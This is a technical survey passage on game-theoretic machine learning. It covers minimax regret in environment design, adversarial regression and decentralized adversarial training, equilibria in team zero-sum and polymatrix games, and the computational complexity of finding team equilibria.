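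"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" compares ReMiDi with a method that generates environments at random and keeps those with the highest regret for training. In one game, the agent pulls one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. If the designer shows the answer, the agent earns 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. If the designer hides it, the agent earns 10 or −10. Guessing when the answer is hidden earns about −9.7 on average, so regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. The regret-based method therefore trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its agent chose more or less at random even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent did no worse on hidden answers and always chose correctly when it could see the answer.

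The robot tests followed the same pattern. The robot had to walk in some environments and guess an arbitrary action in others, and the regret-based method spent most of its training on the guessing task. ReMiDi's four-legged robot scored an average of 257 for walking, compared with −50 for the regret-based one, and ReMiDi also scored higher with the other three robot bodies.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stagnation, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They also gave the regret-based method exact regret scores. In practice, developers have to estimate regret, and errors in those estimates make stagnation less likely. To use ReMiDi, developers need to know which situations can arise in which environments, and this would be hard to work out for a complicated simulator. Beukman and colleagues also cite other objections to minimax regret.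 Gur and colleagues described cases in 2021 where the designer gains by building environments too hard to learn from. Garcin and colleagues showed in 2024 that minimax regret can be a poor objective when developers care about one particular distribution of environments.

### Several defenders and one attacker

Spammers usually send the same message to many organisations, each with its own filter. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, model this as a game in which $n$ learners move first and one attacker follows. Each learner $i$ chooses the weights $\theta_i$ of a linear model that predicts values $y$ from features $X$. The attacker sees all the models and changes the features to $X'$, using the same $X'$ against everyone. It tries to move the predictions towards a target $z$, and larger changes cost it more:

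$$\min_{X'} \; \sum_{i=1}^n \|X'\theta_i - z\|^2 + \lambda \|X' - X\|^2$$

If a share $\beta$ of the examples are attacked, learner $i$ minimises

$$\beta\,\|X'\theta_i - y\|^2 + (1-\beta)\,\|X\theta_i - y\|^2$$

The game is general-sum because the attacker tries to reach a target and incurs a penalty for its changes, while the learners minimize only their own errors.

The learners never interact directly, but each affects the attack that the others face. With a single feature $x$, the attacker's best choice is

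$$x' = \frac{\lambda x + z\sum_i \theta_i}{\lambda + \sum_i \theta_i^2}$$

Suppose that $x$, $y$ and $\lambda$ are all 1 and the target is 3. One learner uses a weight of 1, so it predicts the right value when there is no attack. If a second learner ignores the feature, with a weight of 0, the attacker raises $x$ to 2 and the first learner's error is 1. If the second learner also uses a weight of 1, the same change moves both models' predictions toward the target, so the attacker raises $x$ further, to about 2.33. The first learner's error grows to 1.33 even though its model is the same.

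Substituting the attacker's response into the learners' costs leaves a game among the learners alone, but with more than one feature the costs involve an awkward matrix inverse. Tong and colleagues replace them with a simpler upper bound. Leaving out a constant, learner $i$ then minimises

$$\|X\theta_i - y\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{\lambda^2}\|z-y\|^2 \sum_{j=1}^n (\theta_j^\top \theta_i)^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and also weights that resemble those of the other learners. Even so, they prove that the approximate game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and that all the learners use the same weights in it. Those weights minimise

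$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \frac{\beta(n+1)}{2\lambda^2}\|z-y\|^2 (\theta^\top\theta)^2$$

This is a convex problem that each learner can solve on its own, without knowing what the others have chosen.

If the learners minimised their total cost instead of acting separately, the same algebra would give a factor of $n$ in place of $(n+1)/2$, which for five learners is 5 instead of 3. At equilibrium, each learner shrinks its weights to protect itself but ignores the protection that smaller weights would give the others, so they all end up more exposed than they need to be.

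The theory is weak where it replaces the real game with an approximate one. The constant in the upper bound can be any finite size, and because the weights are bounded, a large enough constant would make almost any penalty an upper bound. The result therefore doesn't show that the two games have similar equilibria. Tong and colleagues also state that the equilibrium solves a regression problem with worst-case changes to the data. The printed proof omits the cross term when squaring a sum, so the two problems aren't exactly equivalent, although both penalise large weights.

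The case for the method therefore depends on experiments. Tong and colleagues tested it with five learners on three datasets, where the attacker tried to raise the quality scores of wines, raise predicted house prices, or make malicious PDF files look harmless. They compared the equilibrium with ordinary least squares, ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, and lasso regression, which penalises their absolute values. The equilibrium models had much lower errors under attack, but on the PDF data they did worse than lasso when there was no attack. Their advantage under attack largely remained when the learners misjudged the attacker, and overestimating its strength worked better than underestimating it.

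These results show that planning for an attack helps, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the game between the learners. The equilibrium is a form of penalised regression, with a penalty that depends on the expected attack. Tong and colleagues chose the ridge and lasso penalties by cross-validation, and acknowledge that such models can degrade quickly when the penalty is too small for the attack. A ridge model with a larger penalty might have done nearly as well.

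### Learners that share with their neighbours

Learners can also help one another directly. In *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023), Cao, Rizk and colleagues connect $K$ learners in a network. Each has its own data and its own attacker, and it can exchange weights only with its neighbours. The attacks may differ in type and strength. Together the learners try to find one set of weights $w$ that minimises

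$$J(w) = \sum_{k=1}^K \pi_k\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_k} Q_k(w;\, x_k+\delta,\, y_k)\Big]$$

Here $Q_k$ is learner $k$'s loss, $\epsilon_k$ limits the perturbation $\delta$ made by that learner's attacker, and $\pi_k$ is the learner's share of influence, which depends on how the network weights its connections. Each attacker appears in only one term, so the attackers are a separable group. If all the learners agree on $w$, the system is equivalent to ordinary adversarial training of one model against one attacker.

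In the "diffusion" version of the method, every learner repeats three steps. It first attacks its own data by finding a perturbation $\hat\delta_k$ that raises its current loss as much as possible. It then takes a gradient step on the attacked data, with step size $\mu$:

$$\phi_k = w_k - \mu \nabla_w Q_k(w_k;\, x_k + \hat\delta_k,\, y_k)$$

Finally, it replaces its weights with a weighted average of its own result and its neighbours':

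$$w_k \leftarrow \sum_{\ell} a_{\ell k}\, \phi_\ell$$

The coefficients $a_{\ell k}$ add up to 1, and they are zero for learners that aren't connected to $k$. In the "consensus" version, each learner averages its neighbours' old weights and then applies its gradient step. Information from one learner reaches the whole network over repeated rounds, without any learner having to share its data.

The strongest convergence result requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. The learners then converge exponentially fast towards the weights that minimise $J$, until their expected squared distance from those weights is of order $\mu$. If they can only approximate the worst perturbation, this adds an error of order $\epsilon$, the largest perturbation limit among the learners. Some simple models, such as logistic regression with a limit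 on the overall size of the perturbation, avoid this error because the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Training Using Diffusion Learning*, used that formula to train 20 connected learners. For neural networks, they prove only that the average of the learners' weights comes close to a point where the objective is nearly flat, and a network with the weights at that point may not be robust.

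They then trained convolutional networks, dividing the MNIST digits among 30 learners and the CIFAR-10 photographs among 25. They compared these learners with isolated learners, which had the same small portions of data but did not communicate, and with a centralised learner that had all the data. The table gives the percentage of attacked test images that the models misclassified. "Overall" attacks limit the total size of the perturbation, and "per-pixel" attacks limit the change to each pixel.

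| Training | MNIST, overall | MNIST, per-pixel | CIFAR-10, overall | CIFAR-10, per-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 26.0 | 24.6 | 66.4 | 84.1 |
| Centralised | 14.1 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 69.5 |
| Diffusion | 13.8 | 8.8 | 39.9 | 61.0 |
| Consensus | 13.8 | 8.2 | 38.5 | 57.8 |
| Consensus, half the learners facing each type of attack | 10.1 | 19.1 | 35.5 | 63.4 |

The large gain over isolated learners is unsurprising, because each had only about 2,000 training images. The networks also beat the centralised learner, which is more surprising because it had the same data as all of them combined. Cao and colleagues suggest that decentralised training finds flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that such minima generalise better. Their plots show flatter regions around the decentralised solutions, but they didn't test whether the flatness causes the robustness.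 The centralised learner is also a fairly weak baseline. It classified about 30% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under per-pixel attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues reached 46% with a single network of a different design and attacks of about the same size.

The last row of the table covers learners with different aims, half trained against overall attacks and half against per-pixel ones. These mixed networks were more robust to overall attacks and less robust to per-pixel ones than consensus networks in which every learner faced the same type of attack. On MNIST, the error under per-pixel attacks rose from 8.2% to 19.1%. A learner that expects only per-pixel attacks would therefore be better off in a network where all the others expect them too. But the method assumes that the learner will keep averaging with its neighbours, and that they will send it their true weights.

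## What equilibrium means with three or more players

PAIRED's guarantee needed an extra assumption because its designer and antagonist may gain by changing strategy together even when neither can gain by changing alone. The same can be true of any group of opponents, and much of the two-player theory then fails, as one small game shows.

### Two attackers and a guard

Two attackers each pick target A or target B, and a guard protects one target. The attackers score 1 if both pick the unprotected target and 0 otherwise, and the guard loses whatever they score. This is a team zero-sum game, in which two sides have opposite payoffs and the members of each side share a payoff but choose independently. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, analyses the same game as a version of matching pennies in which two teammates win only if all three coins match.

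Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that the first and second attackers pick A, and let $g$ be the probability that the guard protects A. The attackers' expected score is

$$U = xy(1-g) + (1-x)(1-y)g$$

Suppose the attackers commit to $x$ and $y$ first. The guard then protects the target where they are more likely to meet, so the attackers score the smaller of $xy$ and $(1-x)(1-y)$. The product of these two numbers is $x(1-x) \times y(1-y)$, which is at most $¼ \times ¼$, so the smaller number is at most ¼. The attackers reach ¼ when they each choose each target with probability ½, so the max-min value is ¼.

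The two players can do better with correlated play, in which several players' choices depend on a shared random signal. If both go to target A when a shared coin lands heads and to target B when it lands tails, they always meet. A guard who can't see the coin will be at the wrong target half the time, so the two players score ½.

Now suppose the guard commits first. The attackers can both go to A and score $1-g$, or both go to B and score $g$, so they can always score at least ½. If $g = ½$, they can't score more than ½. The min-max value is therefore ½, and the duality gap is ½ − ¼ = ¼. In a two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies, the gap would be zero.

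The game has three Nash equilibria. In one, all three players choose A or B with equal probability, and the attackers score ¼. In another, both attackers always pick A and the guard always protects it. The attackers score 0, but neither can improve alone, because a lone attacker at B scores nothing. The third is the same with B in place of A. So the game has no single value, and its equilibrium strategies aren't interchangeable. If the attackers follow the equilibrium at A while the guard follows the one at B, the attackers score 1 every time.

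### What the guard can rely on

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's expected loss at equilibrium is also the most it can lose on average against any opponent. A learner in the guard's place has no such guarantee:

| Equilibrium | Guard's loss at equilibrium | Guard's loss if the attackers coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| All three choose at random | ¼ | ½ |
| Everyone at A, or everyone at B | 0 | 1 |

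The equilibrium with the lowest loss leaves the guard most exposed. To exploit a guard whose strategy is fixed, the attackers don't even need a shared coin. They only need to settle on the same target, and they may do so without communicating. With $g = ½$, their score is

$$U = \tfrac14 + (x-\tfrac12)(y-\tfrac12)$$

If both attackers lean slightly towards A, each gains by leaning further. If they separately follow their own gradients against this frozen guard, they will end up at the same target from almost any starting point.

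This also affects how to measure exploitability. If a tester retrains one attacker while the guard and the other attacker stay fixed at the random equilibrium, the retrained attacker gains nothing and the guard looks unexploitable. But retraining both attackers together doubles the guard's loss.

In this game, the random equilibrium at least gives the guard the right strategy, since $g = ½$ also minimises its worst-case loss. This is because the targets are symmetric. Suppose instead that the attackers score 4 for meeting at A unprotected and still score 1 at B. In one equilibrium, each attacker picks A with probability ⅓ and the guard protects it with probability ⅔. The guard's expected loss is then 4/9 (about 0.44), but it rises to 4/3 (about 1.33) if both attackers switch to always picking A. Protecting A 80% of the time would keep the guard's expected loss at or below 0.8 whatever the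 attackers did. The equilibrium therefore gives the guard the wrong strategy as well as a misleading estimate of its loss.

### Team-maxmin and correlated team equilibria

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies games between a team and a single adversary. A team-maxmin strategy is a set of independent mixed strategies, one for each member, that gives the team the highest payoff it can guarantee. The paper's main result is that, for any such strategy, the adversary has a reply that completes a Nash equilibrium, called a team-maxmin equilibrium. In the two-attacker game, this is the equilibrium where everyone chooses at random.

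No Nash equilibrium gives the team more than the team-maxmin value. The adversary plays a best response at every equilibrium, so the team gets exactly what its strategies guarantee, and that value is the most they can guarantee. The adversary can therefore lose more to a coordinated team than it does even at its worst equilibrium. Farina advises care with the word "equilibrium" here, because the minimax theorem can fail.

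A shared signal turns the team into a single player, and the solution of the resulting two-player game is called a correlated-team maxmin equilibrium. In the two-attacker game, the attackers toss a shared coin, the guard chooses at random, and the value is ½. Farina compares the signal to a set of envelopes, each containing a plan for every member. The team draws one envelope just before play, and the members don't need to communicate at that point. If they have agreed on a rule, each can feed the time on a common clock into the same random number generator and get the same plan. The signal is useless if the adversary can predict the plan.

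*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) measured how much a team loses without a signal. Its worst case extends the two-attacker game to $k$ attackers and $m$ targets, with a guard who can protect all but one. The attackers score 1 if they all pick the unprotected target. They can guarantee an expected score of $1/m$ with a signal but only $1/m^k$ without one, so the signal multiplies their guarantee by $m^{k-1}$. For three attackers and ten targets, it raises the guarantee from 1/1,000 to 1/10.

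Basilico and colleagues also prove that the ratio can never be larger than this if payoffs aren't negative. The independent members can base their play on the team's best correlated strategy. The first member picks each action as often as it did under that strategy, and every other member chooses evenly among the actions it used there. If the correlated strategy chose some combination with probability $p$, the independent members choose it with probability at least $p/m^{k-1}$. The team therefore keeps at least $1/m^{k-1}$ of its guarantee.

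The typical loss was much smaller. In games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, where each player had many actions, two teammates facing an adversary could guarantee only about 1.15 times as much with a signal as without one. The ratio stayed close to 1 even for teams of four. But random payoffs rarely require teammates to match each other exactly, whereas a designer may add a second attacker because some attacks need two. Basilico and colleagues tested some more structured families of games, and in one that models price competition between firms, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

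### Adding payoffs and multiplying them

When both sides are teams, each can do worse because its members lack a shared random signal. *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) defines a team's defensive gap as the amount it loses from having no shared randomness when it commits first. The duality gap is the sum of the two defensive gaps. In the two-attacker game, the attackers' defensive gap is ¼ and the guard's is 0, because a single player has no one to coordinate with.

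For two teams of $k$ players with two actions each, and payoffs between −1 and 1, they prove that the largest possible duality gap is

$$2\left(1 - 2^{1-k}\right)$$

With one player on each side, the largest possible gap is 0, as von Neumann's theorem requires. It is 1 for teams of two and about 1.996 for teams of ten. No gap can exceed 2, whatever the team size. Matching pennies between teams reaches the maximum for each team size if the members of a team have to agree. When both teams' members agree, they play ordinary matching pennies. If only one team's members agree, that team wins, and if neither team's do, the game is a draw. When a team of two commits first, its best strategy is for each member to choose independently at random. The other team's members then all pick the same side of the coin. They lose only if both members of the first team land on the side that beats them, which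 happens a quarter of the time. They win otherwise, for an average payoff of ½. Reversing the order reverses the result, so a team's average payoff is ½ when it commits second and −½ when it commits first, a gap of 1.

The gap can therefore grow as a team grows. In Stackelberg GAN, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues proved that the generators' contribution to the gap shrinks as generators are added. The results differ because Stackelberg GAN averages the generators' payoffs, while the attackers' chances of success are multiplied together.

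The guard game can be scored either way. Suppose each of $k$ attackers earns $1/k$ for picking the unprotected target, whatever the others do. A guard who chooses at random holds them to an expected total of ½. Even if the attackers can't randomize, they can split as evenly as possible between the targets, and the guard can stop only about half of them. Now suppose the attackers score only if all $k$ pick the unprotected target. If they choose independently, they can guarantee an expected score of only $2^{-k}$, although the guard still can't hold a coordinated team below ½.

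| Number of attackers | Gap if payoffs add and each attacker commits to a target | Gap if all must agree and each randomises independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 3/8 |
| 9 | 1/18 | about 0.498 |

When payoffs add, one attacker's choice changes the total by at most $1/k$, so a larger group can get closer to the split it wants. Generators in Stackelberg GAN benefit in the same way. When success requires everyone to agree, one member can turn a score of 1 into 0 in a team of any size, and accidental disagreement becomes more likely as the team grows.

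Opponents gain nothing from a shared signal when their payoffs add, as with averaged discriminators. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals (2026) prove this in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* for a team that faces several adversaries, each with a payoff that depends only on its own action and the team's. They first merge the adversaries into one player who can correlate all their actions. Any equilibrium of the merged game becomes an equilibrium of the original game if each adversary draws its action independently, with the same probabilities as before. In their example, two defenders protect two locations against two intruders and catch an intruder only if both defenders are in the same place. A shared signal would not help the intruders, but it might help the defenders.

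### Why "zero-sum" means less with three players

Team games have two sides with opposite payoffs, but a game with three or more players can be zero-sum without this structure. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. *Conservation Law of Utility and Equilibria in Non-Zero Sum Games* (Belavkin, 2010) describes the added player as passive, with only one available strategy.

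Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose left, 1 each if both choose right, and 0 otherwise. A third, passive player receives −4, −2 or 0 in these cases, so the payoffs always add up to zero. The passive player has no choice to make and the other players' payoffs haven't changed, so the original equilibria remain. Both choosing left and both choosing right are equilibria, even though the first two players prefer left.

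The same construction works for any number of players. It would turn Tong and colleagues' game between spam filters and a spammer into a zero-sum game without making any filter safer. In a two-player game, "zero-sum" means that one player's loss is the other's gain, but with more players it means only that all the payoffs add up to zero. That alone doesn't provide a single value or a worst-case guarantee.

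### What no-regret learning reaches

A different approach is to ask what learners reach if each simply tries to do well. A learner's regret here is the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the others' past moves and what the learner actually earned. A learning rule is "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls to zero or below, whatever the other players do. (This regret concerns past rounds, whereas PAIRED's regret compares policies in one environment.)

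When every player uses a no-regret rule, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a signal recommends an action to each player, and no player would gain by ignoring it and committing in advance to one fixed action. A round chosen at random from the record serves as the signal, and the actions played in that round are the recommendations. Because the players have no regret, no fixed action would have done noticeably better on average over many rounds, so a player would gain almost nothing by committing to one.

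In the two-attacker game's coarse correlated equilibria, the attackers can score anything from 0 to ½. They score 0 in the equilibrium where everyone always picks A, and ½ in the one where they follow a shared coin flip while the guard chooses at random. An attacker who ignored the coin and always picked A would meet its partner only half the time, and its score would fall from ½ to ¼. When the attackers follow the coin, each one's moves look random on their own. Someone who averaged each attacker's moves separately and treated the averages as independent strategies would therefore predict a score of ¼, half the actual score.

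No-regret learning protects the guard while it keeps learning. In any record of play, there is a target where the attackers meet in at most half the rounds, so the guard would have lost at most ½ per round on average by always leaving that target open. A no-regret guard loses about that much or less. But a strategy that is frozen after training may not be safe. If every round of training ended with everyone at A, the guard would have no regret and no losses, and its average strategy would be to protect A every time. After deployment, two attackers could win every round by both going to B.

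Kalogiannis and colleagues point out another weakness of coarse correlated equilibria, which may consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that some alternative always beats. For example, suppose two players each score 1 for reaching the same place and 0 otherwise, and each can travel fast or slowly, but travelling slowly lowers a player's score by 0.1. A shared coin picks the place and tells both to travel slowly, so each scores 0.9. A player who commits in advance to travelling fast to one place meets the other only half the time and scores 0.5 on average. This makes the arrangement a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though travelling fast to the chosen place would always be better. Under many learning rules, players would soon stop travelling slowly, but the no-regret property alone doesn't guarantee this.

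### The exception for zero-sum polymatrix games

A zero-sum polymatrix game keeps more of the two-player theory. Each player uses the same strategy in all its two-player games, and everyone's payoffs add up to zero. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues prove that a linear program finds the Nash equilibria. Write $y_i$ for player $i$'s mixed strategy, $y_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $p_i(s, y_{-i})$ for what player $i$ earns from action $s$. The program is

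$$\min_{y,\,w} \sum_i w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge p_i(s, y_{-i}) \ \text{ for every player } i \text{ and action } s$$

where each $y_i$ must be a probability distribution. The constraints make $w_i$ at least as large as player $i$'s best-response payoff. Since the actual payoffs add up to zero, the $w_i$ can't add up to less than zero, and they reach zero only if no player can gain by deviating alone. A solution is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

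The program is linear because the payoffs are pairwise. Each term in a constraint contains only one opponent's probabilities, so the constraint never multiplies the probabilities of two opponents. For the same reason, correlation among a player's opponents doesn't change that player's expected payoff from a fixed action. If the players reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, their separate average strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

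*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact version for learning. When each player uses their average strategy over all rounds, the amounts the players could gain by deviating alone add up to their total regret divided by the number of rounds. If their regrets total 50 after 1,000 rounds, the possible gains add up to 0.05.

But Cai, Candogan and colleagues also show that other two-player guarantees fail. In one example, player $b$ plays matching pennies against both $a$ and $c$, and $a$ can only play heads. Player $b$ wins if its coin matches $c$'s and loses if it matches $a$'s. In one equilibrium, $a$ and $c$ play heads and $b$ plays tails, with payoffs of −1 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 1 for $c$. In another, $a$ and $c$ still play heads but $b$ chooses at random, and each player's expected payoff is 0.

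Player $c$ could guarantee an average of 0 by choosing at random, but it doesn't do so in any equilibrium. In both equilibria above, it plays heads and would lose every game if $b$ switched to heads. Player $b$, in the middle, has a fixed value because $a$ and $c$ never play each other and so form a separable group, as averaged discriminators do. A learner at the edge of the network is not guaranteed a fixed value.

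Interchangeability fails too. Suppose $a$ tries to match $b$, $b$ tries to match $c$, and $c$ tries to match $a$, while each also tries not to match the player trying to match it. Everyone playing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing tails. But if $a$ plays tails from the second equilibrium while $b$ and $c$ play heads from the first, $c$ gets −2 and could get 2 by switching to tails.

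Some of these games normally have several equilibria. Bailey (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games*, studied zero-sum polymatrix games in which strategies are unrestricted vectors instead of probabilities. If the players' vectors have an odd number of coordinates in total, the game has either no equilibrium or more than one. When equilibria exist, the time average of continuous-time gradient learning approaches the one closest to the starting point.

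Pairwise payoffs aren't enough without the zero-sum condition. Expanding the attackers' score in the guard game gives

$$U = xy + g(1 - x - y)$$

No term contains all three players' choices, so this is a polymatrix game. However, in the game between the attackers, represented by the term $xy$, both gain together. If we count only the games each player takes part in, the payoffs don't sum to zero, and the linear program no longer works. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding an equilibrium between two teams can be as hard as in general-sum games, even when every payoff is pairwise.

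### Which equilibrium to train for

If developers train a single defender and then deploy it unchanged, the best target is usually the strategy that minimises its loss against the opponents' best joint response. The opponents don't need a shared signal to play that response, because against a fixed strategy there is always a best joint response in which each opponent plays one definite action. They only need to find those actions. A shared signal matters when the opponents commit first and the defender can adapt.

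A defender prepared for coordinated attackers can do worse against uncoordinated ones, but in the game where target A is worth 4, the guard does no worse if the attackers keep to their independent equilibrium. A guard who protects A 80% of the time still loses only 4/9, because both of the guard's options lead to the same loss against those attackers.

The choice is harder for a team of learners that has to commit first. Correlated play always guarantees at least as much as independent play, and it turns the problem back into a two-player game. But Kalogiannis and colleagues argue that correlation doesn't always work, because the shared signal it relies on may be unreliable or visible to the opponents, and players may not know who shares their interests. A team without a usable signal can aim for its team-maxmin strategy. An arbitrary Nash equilibrium is a poor goal, since in the guard game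 it could leave the attackers with nothing. Nash and coarse correlated equilibria are more useful for predicting where independent learners might end up.

*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends assuming at least as much coordination as the opponents really have. In its example, each team has two players, everyone starts with action 0, and one team earns 1. If either member of that team switches to action 1 alone, the team's reward falls to 0 or −1, but if both switch, it rises to 2. A method that checks only individual changes would classify the starting point as an equilibrium.

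Checking every joint change soon becomes impossible, because ten teammates with ten actions each have ten billion combinations. Liu and colleagues limit how quickly the number of joint changes they check can grow, and have teammates choose their changes in sequence, each seeing the earlier choices. In large team games, including simulated football, this produced less exploitable strategies than the best earlier method did. The guarantee covers only the joint changes the method allows for, so opponents who can coordinate in other ways may still find a weakness.

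## How hard the equilibria are to compute

Checking whether a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium is easy, because each player's actions can be tried in turn while the other players' strategies stay fixed. Finding an equilibrium can take far longer. With one player on each side, a linear program finds an equilibrium quickly. With two or more on each side, the problem is as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general-sum game, even though the two teams' payoffs are exactly opposite.

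### Problems that always have a solution

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, so the only question is how long it takes to find one. Complexity theorists sort problems like this, which always have a solution that is easy to check, into classes. Three of them matter here:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its cube. Linear programming is in P.
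- PPAD contains problems that have a solution for the same reason that a path with a beginning must have an end. In the standard example, each point in a huge network has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. Given one point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Following the arrows always works, but two small circuits can describe a network with $2^{100}$ points, and the path may pass through most of them.
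- CLS, short for "continuous local search", contains the problems in PPAD that local search is also certain to solve eventually, because each step improves a score until no step can. One example is finding a point where a smooth function is nearly flat.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore solve the whole class quickly.

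P lies inside CLS, and CLS lies inside PPAD, but no one has proved that the three differ. A proof that P differs from PPAD would also show that P differs from NP, which is also unproven. Researchers assume that the classes differ, and Hollender and colleagues cite results from cryptography as evidence. All the hardness results for teams depend on this assumption.

### Results by team size

The results also depend on how precisely the equilibrium must be computed. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. Some approximation is unavoidable because a game's only equilibrium can have irrational probabilities. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a game with two teammates against one opponent.

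An algorithm's running time may be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ or, much better, in the number of digits of precision. Going from $\varepsilon = 0.001$ to $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ multiplies $1/\varepsilon$ by 1,000 but only doubles the number of digits.

| Players | Complexity | What algorithms can do |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | In P | Find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, but not in the number of digits unless P = CLS |
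| Team against several independent adversaries, pairwise payoffs | CLS-complete | The same, with time growing as $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Not even polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ unless P = PPAD |

Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding an equilibrium between a team and a single opponent is in CLS. Their proof replaces the opponent's strategy with its best response, much as Goodfellow and colleagues substituted a perfect discriminator. The team's worst-case payoff then depends only on the team's strategies, and a point where a smoothed version of that payoff is nearly flat yields an equilibrium.

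The matching hardness result covered only large teams until the 2025 paper extended it to teams of two. Without an opponent, two teammates can easily find an equilibrium, because the highest entry in their payoff table is always one. An opponent can remove this shortcut by profiting whenever the teammates' mixed strategies differ. Suppose the teammates score 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. Alone, one could always go left and the other right. If an opponent forces them to use the same mixed strategy, the best they can do is each choose left or right with equal probability, scoring ½ on average. Finding such a shared strategy is CLS-complete in general.

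Substituting a best response doesn't work when both sides are teams, because a team may have to correlate its play to leave the other side no reason to change strategy. In the game with two attackers and a guard, for example, the attackers' best joint reply to the guard's safest strategy leaves the guard no reason to change only if they randomize using a shared coin. That game is still in CLS because the guard is a single player, so the proof can substitute the guard's best response instead.

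Independent adversaries are an exception because they gain nothing from a shared coin. Hollender and colleagues proved that the problem stays in CLS for a team facing any number of them, if all payoffs are pairwise. It is CLS-hard even if every player has only two actions. They also gave a simple algorithm based on gradient descent whose running time grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, a quadratic improvement on the 2023 method. This is compatible with the hardness result, which concerns exponentially small errors such as $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$, where $1/\varepsilon^2$ is $4^n$.

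In June 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues settled the remaining case by proving that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players on each team. It remains PPAD-complete at inverse-polynomial precision, where the allowed error shrinks only as a fixed power of the game's size. General-sum games have the same complexity. With more players, the problem is PPAD-complete even if every payoff is a sum of interactions between pairs of players, so the tractability of zero-sum polymatrix games doesn't extend to teams. Earlier proofs either required three groups of players or assumed that both teams play the same strategies.

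### How the 2026 proof works

The proof translates PPAD-hard problems into a team game, so anyone who could find equilibria quickly could also solve those problems. It builds on Bernasconi and Castiglioni's 2026 proof that general min-max problems are PPAD-hard even when each side's options don't depend on the other's choice. Their construction combines two hard problems, and every approximate equilibrium contains a solution to at least one of them.

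One of the two comes from *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2022). The task is to assign 0, 1 or "undetermined" to every node of a circuit with two kinds of gate. A NOR gate must output 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or a 1 to both outputs, and if its input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. The circuit may contain loops, so working through it gate by gate may not give an answer.

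The other is a linear variational inequality. Given a matrix $D$ and a vector $c$, it asks for a point $z$, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, at which

$$(Dz + c)_i\,(z'_i - z_i) \ge -\rho \quad \text{for every coordinate } i \text{ and every } z'_i \in [0,1]$$

If $Dz+c$ is the gradient of a loss, this condition means that moving any one coordinate can lower the loss by at most about $\rho$.

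For each circuit node, the minimising team holds a list of numbers $x$ and the maximising team holds a list $y$. The squared distance between the lists encodes the node's value. If the inequality has $n$ coordinates, the value is 0 when the squared distance is at most $3n$, 1 when it is at least $3n+1$, and undetermined in between.

A squared distance contains terms such as $x^2$, but a game's payoff has to be linear in each player's probabilities. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore give each team a second copy of its list and use the product $(x-y)(x'-y')$ for each coordinate. The product equals the squared distance only if the copies match. To make the minimising team's copies match, they add a maximising player who chooses probabilities $z_+$ and $z_-$, which may add up to less than 1, and contributes

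$$K\big[z_+(x - x') + z_-(x' - x)\big]$$

to the payoff. If $x = 0.6$ and $x' = 0.5$, this player puts all its weight on $z_+$ and gains $0.1K$. Either teammate can end the loss alone by matching the other. With $K$ large enough, the penalty outweighs everything else in the game, so the copies agree almost exactly at equilibrium. A minimising player does the same for $y$ and $y'$.

The gates are also players. Each NOR gate is a maximising player with three actions. Each of the first two has a high payoff only if its corresponding input node has a value of 1, and the third has a payoff close to zero by comparison. If both inputs are 0, the first two actions have large negative payoffs, so the player chooses the third. The gate's output is the probability of the third action. A PURIFY gate has two players, who compare the input's squared distance with thresholds of $3n + ¼$ and $3n + ¾$ respectively.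 No distance can be close to both thresholds, so at least one of the two outputs is always definite.

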